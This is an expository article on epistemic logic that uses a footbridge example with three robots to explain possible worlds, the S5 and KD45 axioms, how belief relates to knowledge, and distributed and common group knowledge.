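# Individual belief and group knowledge in multi-agent systems: when one agent believes a property holds and the group knows it may fail

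## Possible worlds, knowledge and belief

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief, often for several agents at once. An agent can be a person, a robot or a computer process. In its notation, the formula B_a(□safe) ∧ K_G(◇fail) means that agent a believes every possible future is safe, while a group of agents G knows that some possible future contains a failure. B stands for "believes" and K for "knows", and the subscript shows who believes or knows. The box □ means "in every possible future", the diamond ◇ "in some possible future", and ∧ "and".

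If every future is safe, no future contains a failure, so □safe and ◇fail cannot both be true. The whole formula can still be true, because agent a only believes □safe, and a belief can be false. The group knows ◇fail, and whatever is known must be true, so agent a is wrong whenever the formula is true.

Georg Henrik von Wright began the formal study of statements about knowledge and belief in 1951 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Logic*, 2019), and Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) supplied the interpretation that most logicians still use. On Hintikka's reading, an agent knows a proposition when it is true in every situation compatible with what the agent knows, and believes it when it is true in every situation compatible with what the agent believes. In 1969, Hintikka described this as a division of all possible worlds into those "in accordance with the attitude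 in question" and those incompatible with it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*).

### Worlds and what an agent can tell apart

A possible world is a complete way things could be, in which every proposition is true or false. For example, suppose robot a is about to cross a footbridge. The deck is either loose or firm and the wind is either strong or calm, which gives four worlds: loose-strong, loose-calm, firm-strong and firm-calm. Robot a has a 0.4 chance of falling if the deck is loose and the wind is strong, and otherwise it cannot fall. Nearby, robot b sees the deck but has no information about the wind, and robot c senses the wind but has no information about the deck. Robot a cannot tell any of the four worlds apart, but it believes the deck is firm. The actual world is loose-strong.

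An accessibility relation records, for an agent at a world, which worlds count when one evaluates its knowledge or belief. For knowledge these are the worlds that the agent cannot tell from the one it is in. For belief they are the worlds compatible with what it believes there, and these may leave out the world it is in. Robot a therefore needs two relations:

| At this world | a's knowledge | a's belief | b's knowledge | c's knowledge |
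|---|---|---|---|---|
| loose-strong (actual) | all four worlds | firm-strong, firm-calm | loose-strong, loose-calm | loose-strong, firm-strong |
| loose-calm | all four worlds | firm-strong, firm-calm | loose-strong, loose-calm | loose-calm, firm-calm |
| firm-strong | all four worlds | firm-strong, firm-calm | firm-strong, firm-calm | loose-strong, firm-strong |
| firm-calm | all four worlds | firm-strong, firm-calm | firm-strong, firm-calm | loose-calm, firm-calm |

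A set of worlds, the accessibility relations and a valuation (a list of which basic propositions are true at which worlds) together make up a Kripke model, after the logician Saul Kripke. Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, define truth at a world w of such a model by working up from short formulas to long ones:

- a basic proposition is true at w if the valuation makes it true there;
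- ¬φ ("not φ") is true at w if φ is not, and φ ∧ ψ is true at w if φ and ψ both are;
- K_a φ is true at w if φ is true at every world accessible from w by a's knowledge relation.

The clause for B_a φ is the same, with a's belief relation in place of the knowledge relation.

One evaluates a formula by reading along a row of the table. Robot b's row at loose-strong contains loose-strong and loose-calm. The deck is loose in both, so K_b(loose) is true. The wind is strong in one and calm in the other, so b does not know whether it is strong or calm.

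Because the clause applies to any φ, operators can be nested. At every world b knows whether the deck is loose, so at every world a knows that b knows this, though a does not know which answer b has. Robot a's belief row is the same at every world, so b and c both know that a believes the deck is firm. Four worlds are enough only because the robots have no doubts about who senses what. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues show that such doubts require additional worlds, using the example of a job interview for which both people may be late. Bob has asked a friend to warn Alice that he is late, and he does not know whether the warning has reached her. The model then needs two worlds in which the same people are late, one where Alice knows that Bob is late and one where she does not.

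### The axioms, S5 and KD45

So far, an accessibility relation can be arbitrary. Logicians restrict it with axioms, and most of the familiar axioms correspond to a simple condition on the relation. In the table below, X stands for either K_a or B_a, and → means "if … then".

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning | Condition on the relation | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | X(φ → ψ) → (Xφ → Xψ) | an agent that holds an implication and its premise also holds its conclusion | none | S5 and KD45 |
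| T | Xφ → φ | whatever the agent holds is true | reflexive: every world is accessible from itself | S5 only |
| D | Xφ → ¬X¬φ | the agent never holds both a proposition and its negation | serial: from every world, at least one world is accessible | KD45; follows from T in S5 |
| 4 | Xφ → XXφ | the agent has access to what it holds | transitive: if v is accessible from w and u from v, then u is accessible from w | KD45; follows from T and 5 in S5 |
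| 5 | ¬Xφ → X¬Xφ | the agent has access to what it does not hold | Euclidean: if v and u are both accessible from w, then u is accessible from v | S5 and KD45 |

S5 is the usual system for knowledge, and KD45 for belief. Both use the inference rules modus ponens, which derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ, and necessitation, which derives Xφ from a theorem φ.

Each axiom can be checked against its matching condition. If w is accessible from itself, then a proposition true at every world accessible from w is true at w, which is axiom T. If w is not accessible from itself, a proposition can be true at all the accessible worlds and false at w. Robot a is in this position at loose-strong, where the deck is loose even though it is firm in both worlds of a's belief row. For axiom 5, suppose an agent at w does not know φ. Then φ is false at some accessible world u. By the Euclidean condition, u is also accessible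 from every world accessible from w, so the agent fails to know φ at all of those worlds, and at w it knows that it does not know φ. Seriality ensures that at least one world is always accessible. If none were, every proposition, even a contradiction, would count as true at every accessible world, and the agent would believe everything.

A relation that is reflexive and Euclidean is also symmetric and transitive, so S5 divides the worlds into separate cells, and an agent cannot tell apart the worlds within a cell. Robot b has two cells, one for each state of the deck. A KD45 relation also leads from each world to a cell of mutually accessible worlds, but the starting world may lie outside that cell. Robot a's belief relation leads from every world to the cell of firm worlds, even from the two worlds where the deck is loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hintikka, and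 Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi in their 1995 textbook, treat the failure of T as the defining difference between belief and knowledge.

Philosophers dispute whether several of these axioms hold for human knowledge. Hintikka accepted axiom 4 and rejected axiom 5. He counted a situation in which the agent has learned more as an alternative to its present one, but not the reverse, so his relation is not symmetric. Timothy Williamson has argued against axiom 4 for knowledge that rests on slightly inexact observation. For example, if an agent reading a thermometer cannot tell 10 degrees from 11, or 11 from 12, but can tell 10 from 12, then the relation "cannot tell apart" is not transitive.

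The footbridge example is set up so that neither objection applies. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe two processors that each read two of three variables, with one variable in common. A processor cannot distinguish two states exactly when the variables it reads have the same values in both, and such a relation is always reflexive, symmetric and transitive. The same reasoning applies to robots b and c, which each have one noise-free, two-valued reading, so S5 follows from how their sensors work. S5 would no longer be a safe assumption if the readings were graded and noisy.

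Axiom K and necessitation introduce an idealisation that is harder to avoid, because they hold in every Kripke model whatever the relation. They imply that an agent knows every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it knows, which is called logical omniscience. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that a logically omniscient agent who knows today's date and the rules of the calendar would also know what day of the week 26 July 5018 will be. Hintikka remarked in 1962 that a person who knows p may fail to see that q follows from it, particularly when the statements are complicated, and in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1989) he called the assumption of omniscience "obviously mistaken". One remedy is to admit impossible worlds, which contain contradictions that the agent has not noticed. Another is to treat K_a as implicit knowledge and count a proposition as explicit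 knowledge only if the agent is also aware of it.

The idealisation does little harm in the footbridge example because the reasoning is short, but the example still relies on it. The rule that the bridge falls only if the deck is loose and the wind is strong holds at all four worlds, so all three robots know it. Robot a believes that the deck is firm, so in the model it also believes, without any inference step, that the bridge cannot fall. A real robot would have to store the rule and apply it.

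### Safe and failing futures

Knowledge and belief depend on what holds across several possible worlds, whereas the operators □ and ◇ describe what can still happen from a single world. In the standard picture, which Kripke sketched in a letter to the logician Arthur Prior in September 1958, moments form a tree that may branch towards the future but never towards the past. Each complete path through the tree, called a history, is one way for events to unfold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) stresses that this kind of possibility is objective. Whether an event is still possible at a moment depends on whether some history through that moment leads to it, regardless of what anyone knows. Possibilities in this sense can also expire. Once robot a has reached the far side, it can no longer fall on this crossing, so the footbridge formulas all concern the moment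 before it steps onto the deck.

Computer scientists use the same trees to check programs. Emerson and Halpern (1985), in *Decision Procedures and Expressiveness in the Temporal Logic of Branching Time*, studied computation tree logic, in which a quantifier over paths (A for all paths, E for some path) always comes with an operator for the states along a path, such as G for all of them or F for at least one. In this notation □safe is AG safe: on all paths from here, all states are safe. ◇fail is EF fail: on some path from here, some state is a failure. Let "fail" mean the same as "not safe". Then

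¬AG safe ⇔ E¬G safe ⇔ EF ¬safe ⇔ EF fail.

If not all paths are safe throughout, then some path contains a failure. The formulas □safe and ◇fail are therefore negations of each other, so exactly one of them is true at any world.

AG safe is true at a state exactly when the state is safe and AG safe is true at every possible next state. *Supplement to Temporal Logic* (Goranko and Rumberg, 2024) lists this equivalence among the axioms for this logic, and we can use it to test AG safe one step at a time. We model the crossing as a single step that ends with robot a either across or fallen. Paths in this logic have no end, so each outcome then repeats forever. At firm-strong, firm-calm and loose-calm, the only next state is "across", which stays safe, so □safe is true. At loose-strong, the next states are "across" and "fallen". Because "fallen" is a failure, □safe is false and ◇fail is true.

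□safe and ◇fail quantify over all the histories at once, so a world can settle whether they are true while leaving open whether a falls. This distinguishes them from predictions such as "a will fall". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) presents two readings of the plain future tense that Prior worked out. On the reading he named after C. S. Peirce, "a will fall" is true only if a falls in every history from here, so it is false at loose-strong, where a may get across. On the reading he named after William of Ockham, the sentence has a truth value only relative to one chosen history, a choice that □safe and ◇fail do not require.

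A safe arrival would therefore not prove robot a right. Robot a has a 0.6 chance of crossing safely at loose-strong, but even if it does, its belief that every future was safe was false when it set out. The truth of ◇fail does not depend on how likely a fall is, so it would still be true if robot a fell once in a million crossings.

We can now check the first half of the formula at loose-strong. Robot a's belief row there contains firm-strong and firm-calm. Each has only a safe future, so □safe is true at both and B_a(□safe) is true. Robot a's knowledge row contains all four worlds, including loose-strong, where □safe is false, so K_a(□safe) is false. Robot a does not know ◇fail either, because ◇fail is false at the other three worlds.

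B_a(□safe) is true at all four worlds in the table, and the belief is correct at every world except loose-strong. Robot a has no information that distinguishes loose-strong from the other three. The worlds differ in the deck and the wind, and b sees one of these while c sees the other. Whether K_G(◇fail) is true at loose-strong therefore depends on what it means for a group to know something when each member sees only part of it.

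## How one agent's beliefs relate to its knowledge

S5 restricts an agent's knowledge relation and KD45 its belief relation, but neither system connects the two. As far as those axioms go, robot a could know that the deck is loose and still believe that it is firm. Logicians rule this out with principles that contain both operators. Van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics*, pair three common ones with conditions on the relations:

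| Principle | Formula | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| the agent believes what it knows | K_a φ → B_a φ | at every world, the belief row lies inside the knowledge row |
| the agent knows what it believes | B_a φ → K_a B_a φ | if v is in the knowledge row at u, the belief row at u contains the belief row at v |
| the agent knows what it does not believe | ¬B_a φ → K_a ¬B_a φ | if v is in the knowledge row at u, the belief row at v contains the belief row at u |

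Hintikka proposed that agents believe what they know and know what they believe. Agents know what they believe because they have privileged access to their own beliefs. Robot a satisfies all three conditions because its belief row is part of its knowledge row and is the same at all four worlds.

The same paper proves that, under S5, KD45 and these principles, the belief relation determines the knowledge relation. Suppose an agent cannot tell world u from world v. By seriality, the belief row at v contains some world w. Because the agent knows what it believes, the belief row at u also contains w, so the belief relation links u to v through w. Conversely, every belief link stays inside one knowledge cell, because belief rows lie inside knowledge rows. The knowledge relation is therefore the smallest reflexive, symmetric and transitive relation that contains the belief relation. In such a model,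 an agent cannot tell two worlds apart exactly when it has the same beliefs in both. Robot a's belief relation links each of the four worlds to firm-strong, so all four are in one cell, as in the table.

Even so, no formula that uses only B can replace K. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Aspects of Multi-Modal Logic* gives a three-world example from Halpern, Samet and Segev. The belief relation leads from w1 only to w1, and from both w2 and w3 only to w2. A proposition p is true at w1 and w2 and false at w3. The agent believes p at all three worlds but knows it only at w1, because w2 and w3 are in the same cell of its knowledge partition. Since p is true at both w1 and w2, and the belief relation leads from each of them only to itself, every formula built from p and B has the same truth value at both. K p does not, so S5 knowledge is not equivalent to true belief or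 to anything else such a formula can express.

### How belief can collapse into knowledge

Another principle that seems just as natural is that an agent that believes p also believes that it knows p, or B_a p → B_a K_a p. Logicians call this principle full belief or strong belief. It suits belief in the sense of certainty rather than high probability. Aucher (2014), in *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief*, illustrates the difference with a theorem of arithmetic. Someone who has checked many examples may think the theorem is likely to be true, while someone who has checked a proof several times is certain of it and believes they know it, even though the proof may still contain an unnoticed mistake.

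If we add full belief to S5 knowledge, KD45 belief and the principle that the agent believes what it knows, false belief becomes impossible. Suppose that agent a believes p without knowing it.

1. B_a p and ¬K_a p, by supposition.
2. K_a ¬K_a p, from ¬K_a p by axiom 5 for knowledge.
3. B_a ¬K_a p, from line 2, because a believes what it knows.
4. B_a K_a p, from B_a p by full belief.
5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict axiom D, which rules out contradictory beliefs.

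So a knows everything it believes. It also believes everything it knows, so B_a and K_a are equivalent, and by axiom T every belief is true. B_a(□safe) would imply □safe, which contradicts the ◇fail implied by K_G(◇fail), so the formula B_a(□safe) ∧ K_G(◇fail) could not be true at any world of any model.

Part of the problem arises even without full belief. By lines 2 and 3, an agent that does not know p believes that it does not know p, and by axiom D it then does not believe that it knows p. Hence B_a K_a p → K_a p holds. The logician Frans Voorbraak pointed out that an agent can therefore never be wrong in believing that it knows something, even though it can be wrong about the world.

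### Four ways out

The collapse of belief into knowledge requires axiom D, axiom 5 for knowledge, full belief and the principle that the agent believes what it knows. As Aucher reports, Wiebe van der Hoek showed in 1993 that removing any one of the four prevents the collapse. How much is lost differs a good deal depending on which one is removed.

Removing axiom D helps least. Lines 1 to 4 still hold, so any agent a that believes p without knowing it would believe both K_a p and ¬K_a p, and therefore every other proposition.

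Voorbraak gave up the principle that the agent believes what it knows. His "objective knowledge" applies to any device that processes information, even a thermostat, which can carry information about the temperature without believing anything. Joseph Halpern proposed a smaller change in 1996, keeping the principle only for propositions that do not contain K or B. This blocks line 3, which applies the principle to ¬K_a p. Aucher finds the restriction somewhat ad hoc.

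The footbridge model gives up full belief. Robot a is certain that the deck is firm, but it does not know this at any world. By axiom 5 it knows, and so believes, that it does not know. It therefore believes "the deck is firm and I do not know that it is", which would be a strange belief for a person. It is less strange if K_a describes what an engineer with the full specification would conclude that a's sensors rule out, and B_a describes what a's planner assumes. On this reading S5 remains appropriate, and a can still have false beliefs about the bridge. However, the model cannot represent a robot that mistakenly believes it knows the deck is firm, because of the consequence Voorbraak noticed.

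Such a robot is possible only if axiom 5 is dropped. Aucher argues for dropping it with the example of a professor who is certain that a colleague's seminar is on Thursday when it is on Tuesday. She does not know that it is on Thursday, because that is false. By axiom 5, she would know that she does not know this, and so would believe that she does not know it. But she has no such belief, because she is certain of the day. The same problem arises whenever misperception or deception makes someone certain of something false.

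### Belief as the possibility of knowledge

Stalnaker (2006), in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, keeps full belief and drops axiom 5. In his system an agent believes p exactly when it does not know that it does not know p:

B_a p ⇔ ¬K_a ¬K_a p.

This equivalence follows from the other principles. If agent a believes p, then by full belief it believes that it knows p. By axiom D it does not believe that it does not know p, so it does not know that it does not know p. Conversely, if a does not believe p, it knows that it does not believe p. Because knowing p implies believing p, it also knows that it does not know p. Wolfgang Lenzen first proved the equivalence in 1979. Adding axiom 5 would make the right-hand side equivalent to K_a p, so belief would again be the same as knowledge.

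The logic of knowledge in this system is S4.2, which consists of axioms K, T and 4 and the axiom ¬K_a ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a ¬φ. Since B_a φ is defined as ¬K_a ¬K_a φ, the last axiom is equivalent to B_a φ → ¬B_a ¬φ. This is axiom D for belief, which requires an agent's beliefs to be consistent.

We can adapt the footbridge model to this system by changing a's knowledge row at the two firm worlds:

| At this world | a's belief | a's knowledge in S5 | a's knowledge without axiom 5 |
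|---|---|---|---|
| loose-strong, loose-calm | firm-strong, firm-calm | all four worlds | all four worlds |
| firm-strong, firm-calm | firm-strong, firm-calm | all four worlds | firm-strong, firm-calm |

At firm-strong, agent a now knows that the deck is firm. At loose-strong, it does not know this, but its knowledge row includes firm-strong, so it does not know that it does not know. By the definition, it therefore believes there that the deck is firm. The new knowledge relation is reflexive and transitive but not symmetric, since it leads from loose-strong to firm-strong but not back.

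Unlike in the S5 frames, a's beliefs do not completely determine this relation. The knowledge row at a firm world must equal the belief row, because a's beliefs are all true there, but the rows at the loose worlds may vary. The smallest permissible row at loose-strong contains that world and the two firm worlds, which makes knowledge the same as true belief. Robot a would then know at loose-strong that "the deck is firm or the wind is strong", even though it believes this only because it thinks the deck is firm, and the statement is true only because the wind is strong. Edmund Gettier's 1963 counterexample has the same structure. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford and infers that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones owns no Ford, but by coincidence Brown is in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified and true, but it does not seem to be knowledge. If the row at loose-strong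 instead contains all four worlds, robot a does not know the statement there, because it is false at loose-calm.

A definition between these extremes counts a true belief as knowledge only if no true information would make the agent give it up. If agent a learned that the deck is loose, it would no longer have a reason to believe "the deck is firm or the wind is strong", so that belief does not count as knowledge. Stalnaker regards this condition as sufficient for knowledge but not necessary.

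Another difficulty is that, whichever rows are chosen, an agent whose beliefs are all true knows everything it believes. This follows because an agent that believes p also believes that it knows p. Aucher accepts this result, arguing that the agent's justifications consist of its other beliefs and so are also correct. Robot a is a harder case because it has no reading of the deck. At firm-calm, its assumption that the deck is firm would count as knowledge merely because it happened to be true.

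*Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2017) argues that the principles linking knowledge and belief in this system seem plausible only because they shift between two meanings of knowledge: what an agent's current evidence establishes, and what the agent could come to know from evidence that is "out there". It proposes separate operators for the known and the knowable, and defines belief in terms of both. The system also depends on axiom 4, which Williamson's argument about inexact observation puts in doubt. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* compares two versions of the system that are equivalent with axiom 4. Without the axiom they are no longer equivalent, and in one of them belief no longer satisfies both axiom K and necessitation.

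Another response is to use two knowledge operators. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes (2025), in *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)*, distinguish hard evidence, which is always true, from soft evidence, which may be false. An agent infallibly knows what its hard evidence establishes, and infallible knowledge satisfies axiom 5. The agent believes a proposition if it follows from soft evidence that none of its other evidence contradicts, and fallibly knows it if that soft evidence is also true. Suppose robot a's only evidence about the deck is an old inspection record that lists it as firm. This produces exactly the rows in the table, with infallible knowledge in the S5 column and fallible knowledge in the last column. Full belief holds for fallible knowledge and axiom 5 for infallible knowledge, so the collapse proof fails at line 5, because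 a believes it has fallible knowledge but lacks infallible knowledge.

### Belief as knowledge under an assumption

Moses and Shoham (1993), in *Belief as Defeasible Knowledge*, define belief in terms of knowledge without giving up S5. On their simplest definition, an agent believes φ relative to an assumption α when it knows that α implies φ:

B_a φ := K_a(α → φ).

The assumption might be "my sensor works". For robot a, we can take α to be "the deck is firm". Robot a's knowledge row contains all four worlds, so K_a(firm → φ) is true exactly when φ is true at both firm worlds. Those two worlds make up its belief row, so the definition gives robot a exactly the beliefs it already had.

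It also shows that a false belief comes from a false assumption. If K_a(α → φ) is true, then α → φ is true by axiom T, so if φ is false, α must be false too. Robot a's assumption is therefore false whenever B_a(□safe) ∧ K_G(◇fail) is true.

The simplest definition fails when an agent knows that its assumption α is false, because the agent then knows that α implies every φ and so believes everything. Moses and Shoham therefore offer two variants. In one, an agent that knows α is false believes only what it knows. In the other, it believes nothing, not even what it knows. Aucher objects that all three definitions make belief and knowledge equivalent when α is a tautology, so none of them defines certainty in general. The gap between belief and knowledge does come entirely from α, and someone has to specify α. This is often feasible for a robot, because its designers can list the conditions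 under which its sensors are reliable.

Kuznets (2024), in *Communication Modalities*, explains why computer scientists need such a definition. He studies networks in which a faulty process can behave arbitrarily and have false records of past events. He and his colleagues proved that every state of such a network is indistinguishable, to each process, from a state in which none of the events in its record took place. No process can therefore know that an event occurred, even if every process is working correctly. If processes could act only on what they know, they could never react to an event. However, a process can often believe that an event occurred, relative to the assumption "I am working correctly". This belief is true whenever the assumption is, so a correct process that acts on it acts only when the event really happened.

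The result also limits what one may assume about robots b and c. Robot b knows that the deck is loose only because its sensor reads correctly in every world of the model. If the sensor could fail, b would only believe that the deck is loose, and counting a stuck camera's picture as knowledge would violate axiom T.

### Why certainty feels like knowledge

An agent with full belief cannot tell by introspection whether it knows. In Stalnaker's system, robot a believes at loose-strong that the deck is firm, and so believes that it knows this. At firm-strong it has the same beliefs, but there it does know.

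For any proposition p, B_a p and B_a K_a p are equivalent. Full belief takes a from the first to the second, and the converse holds because knowing p implies p. Ding and Yang (2026), in *A General Theory of Propositional Modal Bundled Modalities*, study "believes but does not know", B_a p ∧ ¬K_a p, as a single operator over S4.2 models. In those models, it amounts to believing that one knows p when one does not. The agent can never believe that it is in this position, because it would have to believe ¬K_a p. Its belief in p already commits it to believing K_a p, and axiom D rules out believing both.

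Baltag and colleagues note that agents cannot separate their fallible knowledge from their other beliefs, so the best they can do is share all their evidence. If b and c asked robot a to report only what it knew, it would report in good faith that the deck was firm.

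## What it means for a group to know

At loose-strong, robot b knows that the deck is loose and robot c knows that the wind is strong. Neither knows that the bridge can fail, because b cannot rule out loose-calm, c cannot rule out firm-strong, and every future is safe at both of those worlds. Whether b and c know it as a group depends on how we define group knowledge. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, consider several definitions reasonable and let the application decide between them. Three of these are standard:

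- E_G φ, "everyone in G knows φ", is true when each member of G knows φ.
- D_G φ, "G has distributed knowledge of φ", is true when someone who knew everything that each member knows would know φ.
- C_G φ, "φ is common knowledge in G", is true when everyone in G knows φ, everyone in G knows that everyone in G knows φ, and so on without end.

### The three operators on the footbridge

Each operator works like K_a, with a relation that combines the members' knowledge relations. For E_G, the group's row at a world is the union of the members' rows, which contains every world that at least one member cannot rule out. For D_G it is the intersection, which contains only the worlds that no member can rule out. For C_G it is the transitive closure of the union. This contains every world that we can reach by a chain of steps, each of which follows some member's row. The rows of b and c at loose-strong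 combine as follows:

| Operator | Row of {b, c} at loose-strong | Is ◇fail true throughout the row? |
|---|---|---|
| D | loose-strong | yes |
| E | loose-strong, loose-calm, firm-strong | no |
| C | all four worlds | no |

Firm-calm is in the last row because b cannot rule out loose-calm, and at loose-calm c could not rule out firm-calm. So b and c have distributed knowledge of ◇fail, although neither of them knows it. Adding robot a to the group does not change this, because a's knowledge row contains all four worlds and so removes nothing from the intersection. Halpern and Moses give the example of a deadlocked computer system. The processes together have the information that reveals the deadlock, but it may be that no process knows of the deadlock until a detection algorithm collects that information.

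The rows also show which operators are stronger. The intersection lies inside each member's row, each member's row lies inside the union, and the union lies inside its transitive closure. A proposition must be true at more worlds to pass the test for a larger row, so for any member i of G:

C_G φ → E_G φ → K_i φ → D_G φ → φ.

The last step holds because every member's knowledge relation leads from each world to itself, so their intersection does too. Halpern and Moses also define S_G φ, "someone in G knows φ", which is between E_G and D_G in strength. No accessibility relation can define S_G, because an operator defined by a relation holds of "p and q" whenever it holds of p and of q. At loose-strong, someone in {b, c} knows that the deck is loose and someone in {b, c} knows that the wind is strong, but neither agent knows both.

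There are infinitely many levels between E_G and C_G. At loose-strong, everyone in {b, c} knows that "the deck is loose or the wind is strong", b from the deck and c from the wind. But b cannot rule out loose-calm, where c would not know it, so b does not know that c knows it. Similarly, in the muddy children puzzle, two children with mud on their foreheads each see the other's mud but not their own. Both know that at least one forehead is muddy, but neither knows that the other knows.

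The levels are not always distinct. Halpern and Moses point out that if several processors base their knowledge on one shared memory, anything they know is common knowledge. The levels are distinct when each processor has its own memory and communicates over a network, as is the case for robots b and c.

The members of a group can themselves be groups. *Logic of (Common or Distributed) Knowledge* (2025) studies such combinations, including common distributed knowledge. We evaluate this by taking the intersection of the rows within each team, then the union across teams, and then the transitive closure. Suppose robots d and e stand on the far bank, and d sees the deck while e senses the wind. At loose-strong, the intersections for {b, c} and {d, e} each contain only loose-strong, and so does the closure of their union. The two teams therefore have common distributed knowledge of ◇fail, even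 though none of the four robots knows it.

### Which operators the formula can use

We can now replace K_G in B_a(□safe) ∧ K_G(◇fail) with each operator. Suppose that a belongs to G and that K_G means E_G.

1. B_a(□safe) and E_G(◇fail), by supposition.
2. K_a(◇fail), because a is a member of G.
3. B_a(◇fail), because a believes what it knows.
4. B_a(¬□safe), because ◇fail is equivalent to ¬□safe.
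5. Lines 1 and 4 contradict axiom D.

C_G(◇fail) implies E_G(◇fail), so it leads to the same contradiction. Neither version can be true at any world of a model in which agent a has consistent beliefs and believes what it knows.

Only line 3 connects knowledge with belief. Halpern proposes keeping the principle it uses only for propositions without K or B, but this still allows line 3, because ◇fail contains neither. Voorbraak proposes abandoning the principle, which does block line 3. Robot a could then have readings that establish ◇fail while its planner ignored them and assumed □safe. On the footbridge, however, robot a lacks this information rather than failing to use it.

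If K_G means D_G, line 2 no longer follows, because a group can have distributed knowledge of something that a given member does not know. This version is consistent because it is true in the footbridge model. Let G be {a, b, c}. At loose-strong, B_a(□safe) is true, as before. The three knowledge rows there have only loose-strong in common, so D_G(◇fail) is also true.

E_G and C_G become possible if we leave a out of the group. The footbridge example does not yet show this, because b and c each lack one reading. If we give both robots both sensors, each robot's row at loose-strong contains only that world. Then E_{b,c}(◇fail) and C_{b,c}(◇fail) are true, and a still believes □safe.

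| K_G means | a belongs to G | a does not belong to G |
|---|---|---|
| C_G, common knowledge | contradictory | possible |
| E_G, everyone knows | contradictory | possible |
| S_G, someone knows | possible if the one who knows is not a | possible |
| D_G, distributed knowledge | possible, and true on the footbridge | possible, and true on the footbridge |

If G has members, the formula with E_G, C_G or S_G describes a disagreement between a and at least one other agent who knows that the bridge can fail. Only D_G also covers the case where no individual agent knows this.

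### What follows if the formula is true

Whichever operator we choose, what the group knows is true, so the formula entails

B_a(□safe) ∧ ¬□safe,

which means that a's belief is false. This argument requires every member to contribute knowledge, so it does not carry over to a group that pools its members' beliefs.

If a belongs to G and K_G means D_G, the group also has distributed knowledge that a is wrong. Agent a knows what it believes, so B_a(□safe) implies K_a B_a(□safe), and whatever a member knows is distributed knowledge in the group. Together with D_G(◇fail), this gives

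D_G(B_a(□safe) ∧ ◇fail).

On the footbridge, b and c have this distributed knowledge even without a, because they both know what a believes.

Agent a cannot believe that it is in this position. At every world in its belief row, □safe is true and ◇fail is false, so the group does not know ◇fail there, and a therefore believes ¬K_G(◇fail). In the footbridge example, a also believes that the combined readings of b and c support its own view, because at firm-strong and at firm-calm b and c would have distributed knowledge that every future is safe.

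### Could the members work it out by talking?

Textbooks and papers often explain distributed knowledge as what the members could learn by pooling what they know. This explanation is inaccurate in general, but it works for ◇fail on the footbridge. If b reports that the deck is loose and c reports that the wind is strong, both can apply the rule that the bridge can fail in those conditions.

One reason is that talking changes what the members know. Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, give the example D_{1,2}(p ∧ ¬K_1 p), which says that agents 1 and 2 have distributed knowledge that p is true and agent 1 does not know it. This formula is consistent, but no conversation could lead both agents to know p ∧ ¬K_1 p, because agent 1 would then have to both know p and not know it. The same is true of the group's distributed knowledge that a is wrong. If a, b and c shared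 all their information, a would know ◇fail and have to give up its belief in □safe, so a would no longer be wrong. D_G describes what the members' combined information implies about the situation before they share it. Ågotnes and Wáng suggest thinking of it as the knowledge of an outsider who has access to what each member knows.

The other reason is that members may be unable to put their information into words, and logicians disagree about what distributed knowledge should be in that case. Van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer, in *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed*, imagine three scientists who have each proved one of three lemmas that together imply a theorem. If the scientists could not combine the lemmas into a proof, it would be unclear in what sense the group knew the theorem. They therefore propose a "principle of full communication", under which a group knows φ only if φ follows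 logically from statements that individual members know. They then show that the definition of D_G by intersection violates this principle.

*Exploring Logical Perspectives on Distributed Information and its Dynamics* (Roelofsen, 2005) gives a smaller counterexample with four worlds, in which two agents have the same pattern of rows as b and c. To adapt it, suppose that the bridge can fail at firm-calm as well as at loose-strong, and that b and c can talk only about whether a failure is possible and what each of them knows, not about the deck or the wind. At every world, each robot's row now contains one world where a failure is possible and one where it is not. Neither robot ever knows whether a failure is possible, each knows that the other does not know, and so on. Each robot therefore knows the same statements at all four worlds, and nothing that b can say would help c. But the intersection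 of their rows at loose-strong still contains only loose-strong, so D_{b,c}(◇fail) is true there.

Roelofsen explains the mismatch by comparing an agent's row with the statements it knows. At loose-strong, every statement that b knows is also true at firm-strong, but b's camera rules out firm-strong. Intersecting the rows preserves the fact that b has ruled out firm-strong, which is lost when only the known statements are collected.

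Van der Hoek and colleagues proved that the two approaches agree in finite models where, for any two worlds, some formula is true at one and false at the other. The original footbridge is such a model, and it would remain one even if failure were the only property the robots could name. Robots b and c could each say "I cannot rule out a failure", which would be false for b if the deck were firm and false for c if the wind were calm. Because the robots know who senses what, the two statements together identify the loose-strong world.

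Roelofsen reports that Jelle Gerbrandy extended this result to larger classes of models, and then gives the exact condition for agreement. Every formula consistent with the members' combined statements must be true at some world in the intersection of their rows. The altered bridge violates this condition at loose-strong, where □safe is consistent with everything b and c can say but false at the only world in the intersection.

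In *Bisimulation and Distributed Knowledge Revisited*, a draft from the same year, Roelofsen argues that both approaches are correct under different assumptions about how agents communicate. If agents can somehow convey which worlds they can tell apart, the intersection is the right definition. If they can communicate only formulas of epistemic logic, group knowledge should be defined as what follows from the statements they know. For robots, the right definition depends on how they are designed to communicate. If b and c can exchange camera images and raw wind readings, the intersection describes what they can find out, but a fixed list of permitted messages might convey less.

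*Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) compares twelve definitions, which vary in whether agents share formulas or raw information, how many formulas they share, whether they take turns, and whether one member or every member has to learn φ. The definition by intersection is the easiest to satisfy, since each of the others implies it. If each agent states a single formula, it doesn't matter whether they take turns or whether one member or every member must learn φ, because an agent can include a conditional in its statement. For example, b can say "the deck is loose, and if the wind is strong, the bridge can fail", which is enough even for a listener who did not know the rule.

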